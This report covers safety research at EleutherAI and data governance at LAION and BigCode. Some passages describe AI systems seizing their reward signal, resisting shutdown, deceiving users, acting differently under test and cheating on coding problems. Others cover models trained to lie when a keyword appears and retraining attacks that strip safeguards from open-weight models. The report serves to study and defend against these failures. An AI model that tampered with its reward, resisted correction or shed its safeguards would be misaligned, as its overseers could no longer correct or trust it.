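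| Interpretability across training | The Pythia models | Repository updated November 2025; still a staff research area in December 2026 | First models finished, research continuing |
| Interpretability across layers | The Tuned Lens | Repository updated November 2025 | Finished; newer work uses other methods |
| Testing proposed alignment schemes, theory of imperfect models, verifiable computation | No traceable project | May 2023 | Apparently never started |

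The last row lists ideas that Huebner called promising but no one had taken on, so it would be unfair to count them as dropped.

Interpretability research started ahead of EleutherAI's other safety work because Biderman and others were already studying how models change during training, and Belrose had taken over the Tuned Lens. To support the research on training, EleutherAI made Pythia, a family of models published with copies saved throughout training and a record of the order of the training data. Researchers had shown little interest in the saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B, but Pythia was smaller and built for this purpose, and much of the later safety research used it.

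### The Minetest sandbox

Many proposals for controlling an AI system assume a firm boundary between the system and whatever corrects it. Huebner expected that boundary to fail because the correcting mechanism is part of the same world as the AI, and the AI may interfere with it. In wireheading, the classic example, a system takes over its own reward signal instead of doing the work meant to earn the reward.

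Huebner's project would let researchers study such failures in Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* particularly emphasizes corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI agent lets its operators update it or shut it down. The long-term goal was to show ordinary training methods producing agents that resist being updated or shut down, and then to find ways to prevent that resistance.

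The project's outline was unusually thorough for volunteer work. It named Huebner as the main contact and someone called JDP as the second, and four more people had expressed interest. They were to produce a prototype, a set of possible alignment tests and a full proposal by December 2022. On 10 January 2023, a user posted the outline as an issue titled *For more people to learn about the EleutherAI/minetest project* (Pantyhose-X, 2023) and asked the maintainers to put it at the top of the README, but nobody commented.

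That July, Huebner and four co-authors presented the software, Minetester, which connects the game to programs for training agents. They demonstrated it with an agent that learned to chop wood. At first the agent flailed around. EleutherAI got it to learn by making it dig constantly, restricting its other movements and rewarding it for getting near trees.

The team then tried to work out how the agent found the trees. When they mirrored a screenshot, the agent turned the other way. It still turned towards trees at night, when they were brighter than the background instead of darker, so it wasn't just steering by light and dark. The team also found a neuron that responded fairly consistently to trees, but they couldn't interpret many of the others, got "diminishing returns" from looking further, and never fully understood the network. This was a reasonable first exercise, but a wood-chopping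 agent has no operator to resist, so they couldn't learn anything about corrigibility from it.

Huebner and colleagues planned to add recordings of human players, games with several agents, and agents that build an internal model of their surroundings. They said there was plenty of room for more volunteers. No later results from the project could be found. The last change to EleutherAI's *minetest-interpretabilty-notebook* (2023), the code for the tree analysis, was on 7 July 2023, the day before the announcement. In April 2026 the main Minetest code was not among EleutherAI's 30 most recently updated repositories, a list that went back to July 2025.

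Huebner was still writing for EleutherAI's blog in October 2024, but the topic had changed to outside evaluation of training data. The sandbox stalled at about the point where work was supposed to move from building software to alignment research, even though it had a plan, a channel, a named lead in one of the institute's top jobs, and little need for computing power.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

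A model may give a false answer even when its internals contain the right one, because it is imitating a common mistake or because its training rewarded answers that people liked. Asking the model directly doesn't solve this. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an attempt to read the answer from the model's internals, starting from Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues.

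The method uses a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and outputs a probability that a statement is true. Researchers don't tell the probe which statements are true. They give it pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and train it to make this penalty small:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two statements. The first part penalizes a probe whose probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalizes uncertainty. The penalty is 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same penalty, so a probe can learn to give high probabilities to false statements and low ones to true statements. The penalty alone also can't rule out that the probe has learned some other property that flips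 between a statement and its negation.

In spring 2023 a team from EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make this kind of probe more reliable by getting it to give the same answer when a statement was reworded and by adding some labelled examples. They tested these changes on models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the project's main paper. The models had been fine-tuned on 12 datasets to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and a useful probe should find the right answer even in those prompts.

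The improved probe barely did better than much simpler ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its best settings averaged 0.648 across all layers. A probe that used only the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.63. The team called the experiments "largely unsuccessful", and EleutherAI said it published them "in the spirit of transparency". Anyone planning to try the same thing can find out that it didn't work, which isn't possible with the sandbox.

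The main paper had a more encouraging result. Its best probe, which did learn from labelled answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful contexts. This is good evidence that the models still contained the right answer in an easily readable form. However, the researchers had trained the models to make mistakes when a keyword appeared, and a model that learned to deceive people on its own might store its knowledge quite differently.

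The project also produced a library for running these methods. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) has 17 authors, six of whom gave EleutherAI as an affiliation. Others came from Redwood Research, several universities and Microsoft, and four were independent. They submitted the paper in December 2023, and it came out in October 2025, by which time another group, Cadenza Labs, hosted the code. Laurito and colleagues still refer questions to EleutherAI's Discord. EleutherAI's own repository for the subject was updated on 20 April 2026, but so were two others that day, so this may have been routine maintenance.

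### From a chat thread to sparse autoencoders

A small group produced one of EleutherAI's best-known safety results outside Huebner's plan. In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread in the server's channel for community research projects, the group moved its work there, and by September it had a paper.

They were working on a basic obstacle to understanding language models. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't work out what a model is doing by labeling each neuron. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features (concepts or patterns in text) than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons, with different features sharing the same ones. This can work because most features are absent from any given piece of text.

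Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to undo the overlap with a second, much smaller network. A sparse autoencoder takes in a list of the model's activations, x, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few learned features. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and c contains the strength of each feature. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second charges for every feature the autoencoder uses. Raising α makes it use fewer features but copy less accurately. The smallest Pythia model they used has 512 activations at each point they studied, so an autoencoder with twice as many features has 1,024 to choose from.

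The researchers couldn't inspect thousands of features by hand, so they had GPT-4 look at text that activated a feature and write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict when the feature would be active in other text, and closer predictions earned higher scores. Of the first five features in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W'" scored 0.55 and "legal terms and court case references" only 0.19. One description was misleading and scored −0.11. In the model's early layers, the features scored well above individual neurons and features found by older methods, on average. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

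The features also affected the model's predictions. When the researchers removed one that responded to certain apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict an "s" next. In another test, they edited the activations so that the model continued a sentence about Alice giving a snack to Bob as if Bob were Vanessa. They needed to change fewer of the new features than of the components found by an older method.

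The autoencoder's copies left out information that was important for predicting text. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with the copies, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Cunningham and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features might one day let people guarantee that a model won't deceive them, but a list with gaps this large can't support that guarantee.

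Nobody in the group appears to have been on EleutherAI's payroll, though several had outside support. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, helped Cunningham, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Logan Riggs. Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Aidan Ewart came from the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Lee Sharkey, whose earlier experiments had inspired the project, worked at Apollo Research. CoreWeave provided computing power through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for its models. Belrose discussed the experiments with the group, and Biderman, Huebner and Leo Gao commented on drafts.

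When EleutherAI later counted the paper among its achievements, an outsider objected that Apollo had done most of the work and EleutherAI had only supplied computing power. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, which it offers to any volunteer whose work it organises, and only Sharkey listed Apollo. Bylines are therefore an unreliable way to count who worked for whom. EleutherAI also contributed more than computing power, because Cunningham's thread on its chat server gave people with different funders a place to work together.

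Volunteers were well placed to do this research because Pythia was free and training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single chip. By the autumn more than half a dozen people were working on follow-ups in a new channel. Anthropic and OpenAI later used sparse autoencoders on much larger models, as the references in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) show.

EleutherAI's staff kept developing the method and also looked for a better one. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Belrose published "Transcoders beat sparse autoencoders for interpretability", which is cited in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). Shabalin had co-authored Minetester, so at least one contributor to that sandbox stayed in safety research after it stopped.

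### Deep Ignorance: leaving hazardous knowledge out

Four years after publishing the Pile with most of its troubling content left in, EleutherAI tested the effect of removing such content. Most earlier safeguards for open-weight models failed within a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

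The researchers chose knowledge related to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a test with multiple-choice questions about subjects close to the dangerous ones but not dangerous themselves, so they could publish their results.

Their filter first searched each document for about 6,000 specialised terms. More than 90% of documents contained at most one of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then identified which of the remaining documents were about the hazardous subjects. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

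The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for their data. Each saw 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the last 50 billion in a final phase with more specialised text:

| Model | Treatment of the training data |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | No filtering |
| Strong filter | Removed every document that failed the word search, about 8% of the main data and 9% of the final phase |
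| Weak filter | The same for the main data, but used the classifier to rescue harmless documents in the final phase, where it removed about 5% |

They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject.

Filtering brought the models' scores on the hazardous questions close to random guessing, with little or no loss in general knowledge. EleutherAI's blog summary, *Deep Ignorance*, mentions a slight drop on one general test with the strong filter. The researchers had expected more damage from discarding so much data, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

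The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on scientific papers about the hazardous subjects, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of it but still did worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of this training. It also failed when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which didn't change what the filtered models knew about the hazardous subjects. Measured by the amount of further training, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after the original training.

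The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many organisations could afford. EleutherAI calls the models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-proof, and doesn't expect filtering to hold against someone with unlimited good data. Finding the right 300 million tokens may be harder for an attacker than getting the chips, and the researchers hope filtering is enough to stop people who can't find them.

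A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers put a summary of the relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up the information it lacked. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

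O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false information about the hazardous subjects, on the theory that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This training often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subjects to guess better.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. The revised test still measures only factual knowledge, which is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The researchers took the filter's search terms from the same papers as the test questions, so the filter may work less well on hazards for which nobody has assembled such a collection. The models were also small and trained on far less data than a leading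 company would use.

Other researchers have already refined the approach. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), filtering individual tokens works better than removing whole documents.

This was a different kind of project from Cunningham's thread. Three of the ten authors gave EleutherAI as their affiliation: Kyle O'Brien, Biderman and Quentin Anthony, its head of high-performance computing. The other seven were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two of those were also at Oxford. CoreWeave donated the chips for developing the filters, the retraining attacks ran on a British public computing cluster, and a Cambridge fellowship paid part of O'Brien's costs. EleutherAI credits nobody as a volunteer, though it thanks more than twenty people for discussions. Training several models from scratch takes money and months of coordination, and Biderman had wanted employees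 for longer projects of this kind.

Still, volunteering may have helped indirectly. O'Brien had contributed to the latent knowledge library while working at Microsoft. O'Brien has since moved on to build a new safety lab, Geodesic Research.

### A summer programme for newcomers

By 2025 many people with no research experience were joining the Discord server wanting to help, and EleutherAI had no good way to put them to work. Members talking in the off-topic channel came up with the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), in which newcomers would join projects run by experienced researchers. They organised the first one for that August at short notice and without a budget.

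The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week. The other ten ran to the end, when 99 participants (70%) were still active. In its May 2026 retrospective, EleutherAI calls this rate "surprisingly decent" and expects a lower one in the second year.

SOAR's record looks much better than the group's earlier experience of volunteers who took on work and gradually disappeared. SOAR gave each participant a mentor and a project that someone else had defined. According to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*, the programme also lasted only five weeks, and enthusiasm is easier to keep up for five weeks than for a year. The organisers had also turned away roughly 70% of applicants, probably including many of those most likely to quit. Without a similar group who worked alone,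 it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the mentoring.

Some participants who stayed to the end still hadn't finished their projects and kept working for months afterwards. By May 2026 they had at least four papers accepted at workshops, with more under review. Most of the people involved in the papers had not published before. Other projects produced a Python package or a website.

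Some SOAR projects dealt with safety or interpretability, but the programme wasn't specifically about safety. One of the four papers proposes a way to reduce a model's false statements. The others are about piano music, audio compression and how models process spatial information in images. SOAR's main value for alignment may be as training. One participant, a physicist, went on to MATS and thought they had got in because of SOAR.

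### The current safety programme

EleutherAI now has two main lines of safety research, both run by Belrose's interpretability team. In the first, which continues from Deep Ignorance, the team looks for safeguards that survive when people retrain an open-weight model. In the second, it studies bad behaviour in models, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or acting differently when being tested. In early 2026 the team's public code included work on removing knowledge from trained models and a tool for generating programming problems that a model can cheat on.

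EleutherAI also runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation. The name suggests support for more projects like Deep Ignorance, but EleutherAI's description of its programmes gives no budget, participants or results. People linked to the two organisations had already worked together on a research agenda. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 problems in making open-weight models safer, from choosing the training data to monitoring models after release. Its co-authors include Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI.

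About a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators work alongside the staff, and there is little distinction between them and employees on the Discord server. The server is less focused on teaching than it was when the reading groups were running, and EleutherAI now asks people who come to learn about AI research to mainly watch.

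## LAION-5B: safety labels, illegal images and a repaired dataset

O'Brien and colleagues trained the Deep Ignorance models themselves, so they could keep rejected documents out of the training data. LAION had no such control because it published datasets for other people to train on. When LAION released LAION-5B in March 2022, it labelled sexual images and left users to decide whether to remove them. In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford University reported that some of the dataset's links led to images of child sexual abuse, which users could not legally keep.

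LAION's *Team* page lists five founders: Christoph Schuhmann, Jenia Jitsev, Richard Vencu, Romain Beaumont and Robert Kaczmarczyk. Contributors to LAION-5B worked without pay and organised the project on Discord. Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, sponsored it.

### A list of links

LAION's software searched Common Crawl for images with alt text, the short description a website can provide for people who can't see an image. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, to discard poor matches. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that this cut about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion.

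LAION published each image's web address, caption, size and several scores, but not the image itself. Developers who wanted to train a model had to download the images, which took about a week with ten machines.

This made it hard to remove anything later, because LAION could delete a link from its own list but not the image from the website or from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann and colleagues presented the links as an advantage for privacy, since if you persuade a website to take down your picture, the link stops working and the picture drops out of the dataset. However, this only affects people who download the images afterwards.

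Correcting the list was risky too. If LAION had published a version with only the illegal links removed, anyone with an old copy could have identified those links by comparing the two.

### Warnings about LAION-400M

LAION knew about the risk of illegal images before it built LAION-5B. Its previous dataset, LAION-400M, came out in August 2021 with about 413 million links. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) wrote that LAION couldn't guarantee that Common Crawl was free of illegal content and felt "obligated to try our best" to filter it out. The software tagged images that looked sexual, then dropped any tagged image whose caption or content suggested a child. It didn't check for children in sexual images that it had failed to tag.

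The team checked the tagger by hand on 3,456 images:

| | Tagged as sexual | Not tagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 4 | 8 |
| Not sexual | 73 | 3,371 |

The tagger was right about 97.7% of the images but missed eight of the twelve sexual ones. A program that called every image harmless would have been right 99.7% of the time. Schuhmann thought sexual images were rare enough, at under 1%, "to make this not an issue". But at the same rate, eight misses in 3,456 images would mean nearly a million in the whole dataset, though this estimate is very rough. The tagger may also have marked some of the eight as "unsure", in which case the second step would still have covered them.

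LAION also offered a public search page for the dataset, and users soon complained that harmless searches returned pornographic and violent images. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tried it that September and got the same result, including depictions of rape and of sexist and racist stereotypes. To find out whether the search software was to blame, they searched the dataset itself for entries that contained an ordinary word and had a sexual term in the caption or web address. For one such word they found 11,782 entries, of which LAION's tagger had marked 164 as sexual and 9,327 as unlikely to be sexual.

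These counts may well be too high. The list of sexual terms included "hot", which is also part of "photo", and Birhane and colleagues don't mention limiting the search to whole words. But what they saw on the search page was clear.

LAION didn't respond in print at first. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper published about a month after the audit, doesn't cite it, though the team may have finished writing before the audit appeared. The paper repeats that under 1% of images were sexual and that users could filter them out. By then LAION was already collecting links for LAION-5B.

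In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues credited the audit with motivating better labels. They also cited it in the datasheet, in answer to a standard question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. LAION thus used outsiders' criticism of its previous dataset as the impact analysis for one 14 times larger.

### Labels that users could ignore

For LAION-5B, the team trained a new detector for sexual images. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The detector, a small neural network, converts this list into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the image is sexual. *LAION-5B*, the release announcement (Beaumont, 2022), counted images scoring above 0.5 as unsafe, which was about 3% of the dataset. Users could choose a different threshold. A lower one catches more sexual images but also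 removes more harmless ones.

The detector correctly classified about 96% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. If 3% of the images in LAION-5B were sexual and the detector missed one in 25 of those, about 7 million sexual images would have no warning label.

The detector also couldn't tell legal images from illegal ones. LAION used CLIP separately to remove illegal content, and Beaumont promised only that it did so "to the possible extent". Schuhmann and colleagues kept other offensive images, with labels, so that researchers could study how to clean up datasets. This was defensible for legal pornography, which some researchers have good reasons to keep and most users will want to remove.

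Specific people were responsible for the labelling. Beaumont's announcement credits Schuhmann with prototyping the safety model, Beaumont with producing the labels, and Kaczmarczyk with checking samples by hand. NVIDIA based its *NSFW Classifier*, part of its software for preparing training data, on LAION's detector.

But nobody was responsible for making sure people used the labels. LAION wrote in the datasheet that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it was. This was only advice, because the licence allowed any use. In the same paper, Schuhmann and colleagues list Stable Diffusion among the dataset's successful applications. The Stanford researcher David Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that developers had trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on a broad part of the dataset, including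 images labelled as sexual. Stability AI disputed part of this, saying that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5.

It was also unclear who should handle complaints, though the dataset's makers had asked the public to report problems. Hugging Face hosted the list and LAION maintained it. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), someone reported a disturbing entry on Hugging Face in August 2022. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later, in March 2023, that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway.

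### The Stanford study

Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied harm caused by technology. The study began around September 2023, after the AI researcher Alex Champandard found a suspicious entry in LAION-5B. Thiel told Hendrix that the person who raised the problem hadn't been able to get anyone to act on it.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers never looked at the images. They sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its hash, a code calculated from the image, with the hashes of known abuse images. Unlike ordinary hashes, which match only exact copies, PhotoDNA's hashes still match after small changes to an image.

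Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five links per second by default. At that speed, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. The team therefore started with a sample and used confirmed matches to choose what to check next. They also compared exact hashes with a database of known images, and used a classifier to look for abuse images that weren't in any database. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) then examined the matches where they could.

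The study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed but may also have been real. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so developers may have trained models on illegal images that nobody could check any more. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times the number found.

Even 3,226 is less than one in a million of the dataset's links. A model can combine things it has learned separately, so Thiel didn't argue that these images were the main reason image generators could produce abuse material. But each image records the abuse of a real child, and some appeared repeatedly, which could make a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

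Thiel credited LAION with trying to filter the data but told 404 Media that this was "not nearly enough". LAION had relied on keywords, some of which made little sense, and apparently hadn't consulted any child safety experts. With their help, Thiel said, it could have removed every known abuse image while collecting the links. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that a rush to release things was to blame.

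The criticism is fair, because LAION's leaders knew about the danger. In 2021 Vencu had told a researcher on Discord that LAION had tried to remove such images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

Thiel could do the study only because LAION had published its data, and he suspected that companies' private datasets had the same problem to varying degrees. LAION had made much the same argument for openness when it released LAION-5B. The argument turned out to be right, but outsiders didn't measure the problem until almost 21 months after the release, and developers trained models on the data in the meantime.

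### Who could lawfully check?

Volunteers probably couldn't have lawfully searched for and opened such images. According to 404 Media, most American institutions, including Thiel's, weren't allowed to view abuse images as of December 2023, even to verify a match. Two researchers at Purdue University could do so because local police had deputised them, and they worked in a secure police facility. Canadian law made exceptions for research. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and reports abuse images, had an agreement with prosecutors.

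Volunteers may also have been at risk without looking at the images. LAION's software had to download each image to compare it with its caption, and members of the Discord server did some of this work on their own computers. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann thanked friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with". Some of these people's computers may have briefly held illegal images. The links' legal status was also uncertain, and no court had yet decided who is responsible when software gathers illegal images from the web.

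Comparing hashes was a much safer option. It doesn't require anyone to view an image, and LAION's software was already downloading every candidate. What LAION lacked was a list to compare them with, which it could only get from specialist bodies:

| Organisation | Contribution to the Stanford study | Contribution to LAION's repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | PhotoDNA | None reported |
| C3P (Canada) | Staff who could examine matches | 14 million hashes |
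| National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (US) | A database of exact hashes | None reported |
| Thorn, a child safety group | A classifier for previously unknown images | None reported |
| IWF (UK) | None reported | 2.2 million hashes |
| Human Rights Watch | None reported | 399 links that might expose children's private information |

In a Hugging Face discussion opened by mattmdjaga, *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member didn't think LAION had all of the American centre's hashes, and said that catching everything would mean hiring people to review each image. Getting access to hashes is a real obstacle for a volunteer group, but LAION received lists from both IWF and C3P by the end of March 2024, while it was working on the repair. Those organisations may have been more willing to help after the scandal, though LAION doesn't seem to have asked them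 before it first released the dataset.

### Withdrawal and repair

On 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, LAION announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets "in an abundance of caution" (LAION, 2023). It defended its original filters and said it was already working with the IWF. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of the illegal data.

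LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually give an organisation time to fix a flaw before they make it public. Stanford had reported the links to child protection bodies, which could try to get the images taken down, but warning LAION earlier would have let it withdraw the dataset sooner. However, Stanford got involved because an ordinary complaint had had no effect.

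LAION released the repaired dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed, by matching them with the hashes and links its partners had supplied. LAION could do this without downloading the suspect images again because it already had hashes for the images in LAION-5B. It had calculated them in March 2023 for another purpose, to detect whether someone had replaced the image behind a link.

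LAION removed tens of millions of other links along with the illegal ones, so that comparing the old and new versions would not reveal which links were illegal. People with an old copy can clean it by deleting everything that is missing from the new version. LAION now offers two versions of the repaired dataset, one with most sexual images removed and one that keeps more of them. It asks anyone who wants either version to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

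LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but it is an upper limit only for images that its partners knew about in July 2024. LAION also argued that the number refuted claims of "many thousands" of illegal links. A search for known images can't refute those claims, because it misses images that nobody has reported.

LAION was clearly responsible for the repair, but it could only clean its own list. It urged everyone with an old copy to delete or clean it but could not force them to. Models trained on the old data were also still in use. Thiel estimated that probably thousands were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and thought these models did more harm than the dataset. Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

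## BigCode: handling personal data and opt-out requests

LAION could clean its own list of links but couldn't make anyone delete an old copy. BigCode, which built datasets of computer code, tried to plan for this problem. It let programmers ask for their code to be removed and required anyone who downloaded the data to agree to switch to newer versions.

BigCode grew out of a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, one of the people behind BigScience. The two companies announced BigCode in September 2022. A month later the project released The Stack, a collection of code from public repositories on GitHub. In May 2023 it released StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model for writing code, under a licence that restricted its use, as BLOOM's did.

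BigCode accepted people with a professional research background and time to spare, and by May 2023 it had 675 participants. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) estimates that company employees put in the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and volunteers at least as many hours in total. If so, volunteers did at least half the work, but the companies ran the project. ServiceNow had spent several months collecting code before the launch, both companies supplied the computing power, and everyone on the original core team worked for one of them.

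### Decisions, duties and contacts

The governance card describes how BigCode made decisions and what it promised to do with people's data. Members settled most questions in working groups and smaller task forces. If they couldn't agree, the group's lead stepped in. A steering committee led by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face had the final say. Anyone could propose a new group and lead it if the committee approved.

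Hughes and colleagues planned to update The Stack every three months to remove code whose owners had objected and any personal data or malicious code that people had reported. If BigCode could no longer maintain the dataset, it planned to stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict how people could use it.

People who found a problem in the data could email a shared address, but Hughes and colleagues don't name anyone responsible for answering those emails or processing the opt-out requests. De Vries had opened an issue for an opt-out task force in the project's administrative tracker. In March 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project/admin issues and pull requests* still listed the issue as open, with no comments.

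### What happens to an opt-out request

BigCode built the first versions of The Stack from code with permissive licences, which let others reuse it with few conditions. Hughes and colleagues took such a licence as a sign that the owner was willing to share, but recognised that many owners had chosen theirs before companies began training models on code. They therefore let people opt out. According to the card and BigCode's own instructions, a request goes through four steps:

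1. A programmer enters a GitHub username on a web page called "Am I in The Stack?", which lists that user's repositories in the dataset.
2. A link on the page opens an issue in a public opt-out tracker, with the request already written. The programmer can ask BigCode to remove everything or only certain repositories.
3. Software checks that the request comes from the GitHub account that owns the code.
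4. BigCode stores the request and leaves the code out of the next version.

This was much simpler than the original process described in *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), in which people had to fill in a form, accept an invitation to a private repository and then open an issue there.

| Version | Last day for requests | Release | What BigCode removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 31 October or 15 November 2022 | 1 December 2022 | 138 repositories, after 9 requests |
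| 1.2 | 9 February 2023 | 20 March 2023 | Repositories of 44 people, including earlier requests |
| 2.0 | 20 November 2023 | Early 2024 | 1,561 repositories of 91 users and organisations |

The earlier date in the first row comes from *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a smaller model that preceded StarCoder, and the later one comes from BigCode's website. The nine people had asked BigCode to remove 299 repositories, but 161 of those had never been in the dataset because they lacked a permissive licence. The figures for version 2.0 come from *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024).

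BigCode doesn't appear to have published processing times, but the table allows a rough estimate. People who asked just before one of the first two deadlines waited two to six weeks. Anyone who asked the day after the February 2023 deadline waited about a year.

By February 2026 the opt-out tracker had 1,664 issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*. BigCode had removed code from only 91 users and organisations for version 2.0, so most requests probably arrived after that version's deadline. One reason may be that version 2 also included code with no licence, whose owners had never given anyone permission to reuse it.

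During workshops and interviews in early 2023, BigCode's members asked 50 people what they thought of the dataset. None of those they interviewed wanted to opt out. People who did opt out told BigCode that they would have preferred to be asked first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying. Some also thought their code was too poor to train a model on. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a defender of the dataset argued that letting people opt out was better than collecting code in secret, as companies usually did. A critic replied that BigCode also had the option of asking for permission.

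### What an opt-out can't undo

Removing code from the next version of the dataset doesn't remove it from models already trained on it. Hughes and colleagues write that nobody yet had a reliable way to take specific information out of a trained model. In *Legal issue(s)*, the programmer arborelia complained that although BigCode had removed their code from version 2.1, Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which BigCode had used to train StarCoder2. The rule about switching to newer versions didn't help, because the data used to train a finished model can't be replaced.

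Old copies of The Stack also stay in use. People had downloaded it 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode relied on them to update their copies as promised. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on StarCoderData, the cleaned-up version of The Stack that BigCode used for StarCoder. That version reflects opt-out requests only up to 9 February 2023, so someone who opted out that March could have code in the training data of a model released three years later.

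Authors can't opt out on behalf of people who have copied their code into other repositories, as permissive licences allow. Contributors to shared projects can't always opt out either. In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, an open-source operating system, wanted the project's code removed from the dataset but lacked the authority to request it. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, other contributors objected that the project's licence already allowed this use, and one wanted models to train on the code so that they would get better at working with NixOS. A participant put the question on the agenda of the NixOS steering committee.

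### Finding personal data in code

Programmers sometimes leave passwords or email addresses in files they publish. BigCode first looked for these with pattern-matching rules like BigScience's but found the rules too inaccurate, especially for keys, the secret codes that let a program use an online service. It then decided to train a detector, which needed thousands of labelled examples.

Eighteen BigCode volunteers looked through samples of 300 types of file to find ones that weren't really code. To label personal data, however, BigCode hired 1,399 people through Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, because a delay in the labelling would have held up the whole project. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the workers were paid $7.30 an hour and recruited only in countries where that bought at least as much as $16.50 did in the United States, then the highest state minimum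 wage. The average worker spent 3.1 hours and earned about $27. Hugging Face paid the total of $39,000.

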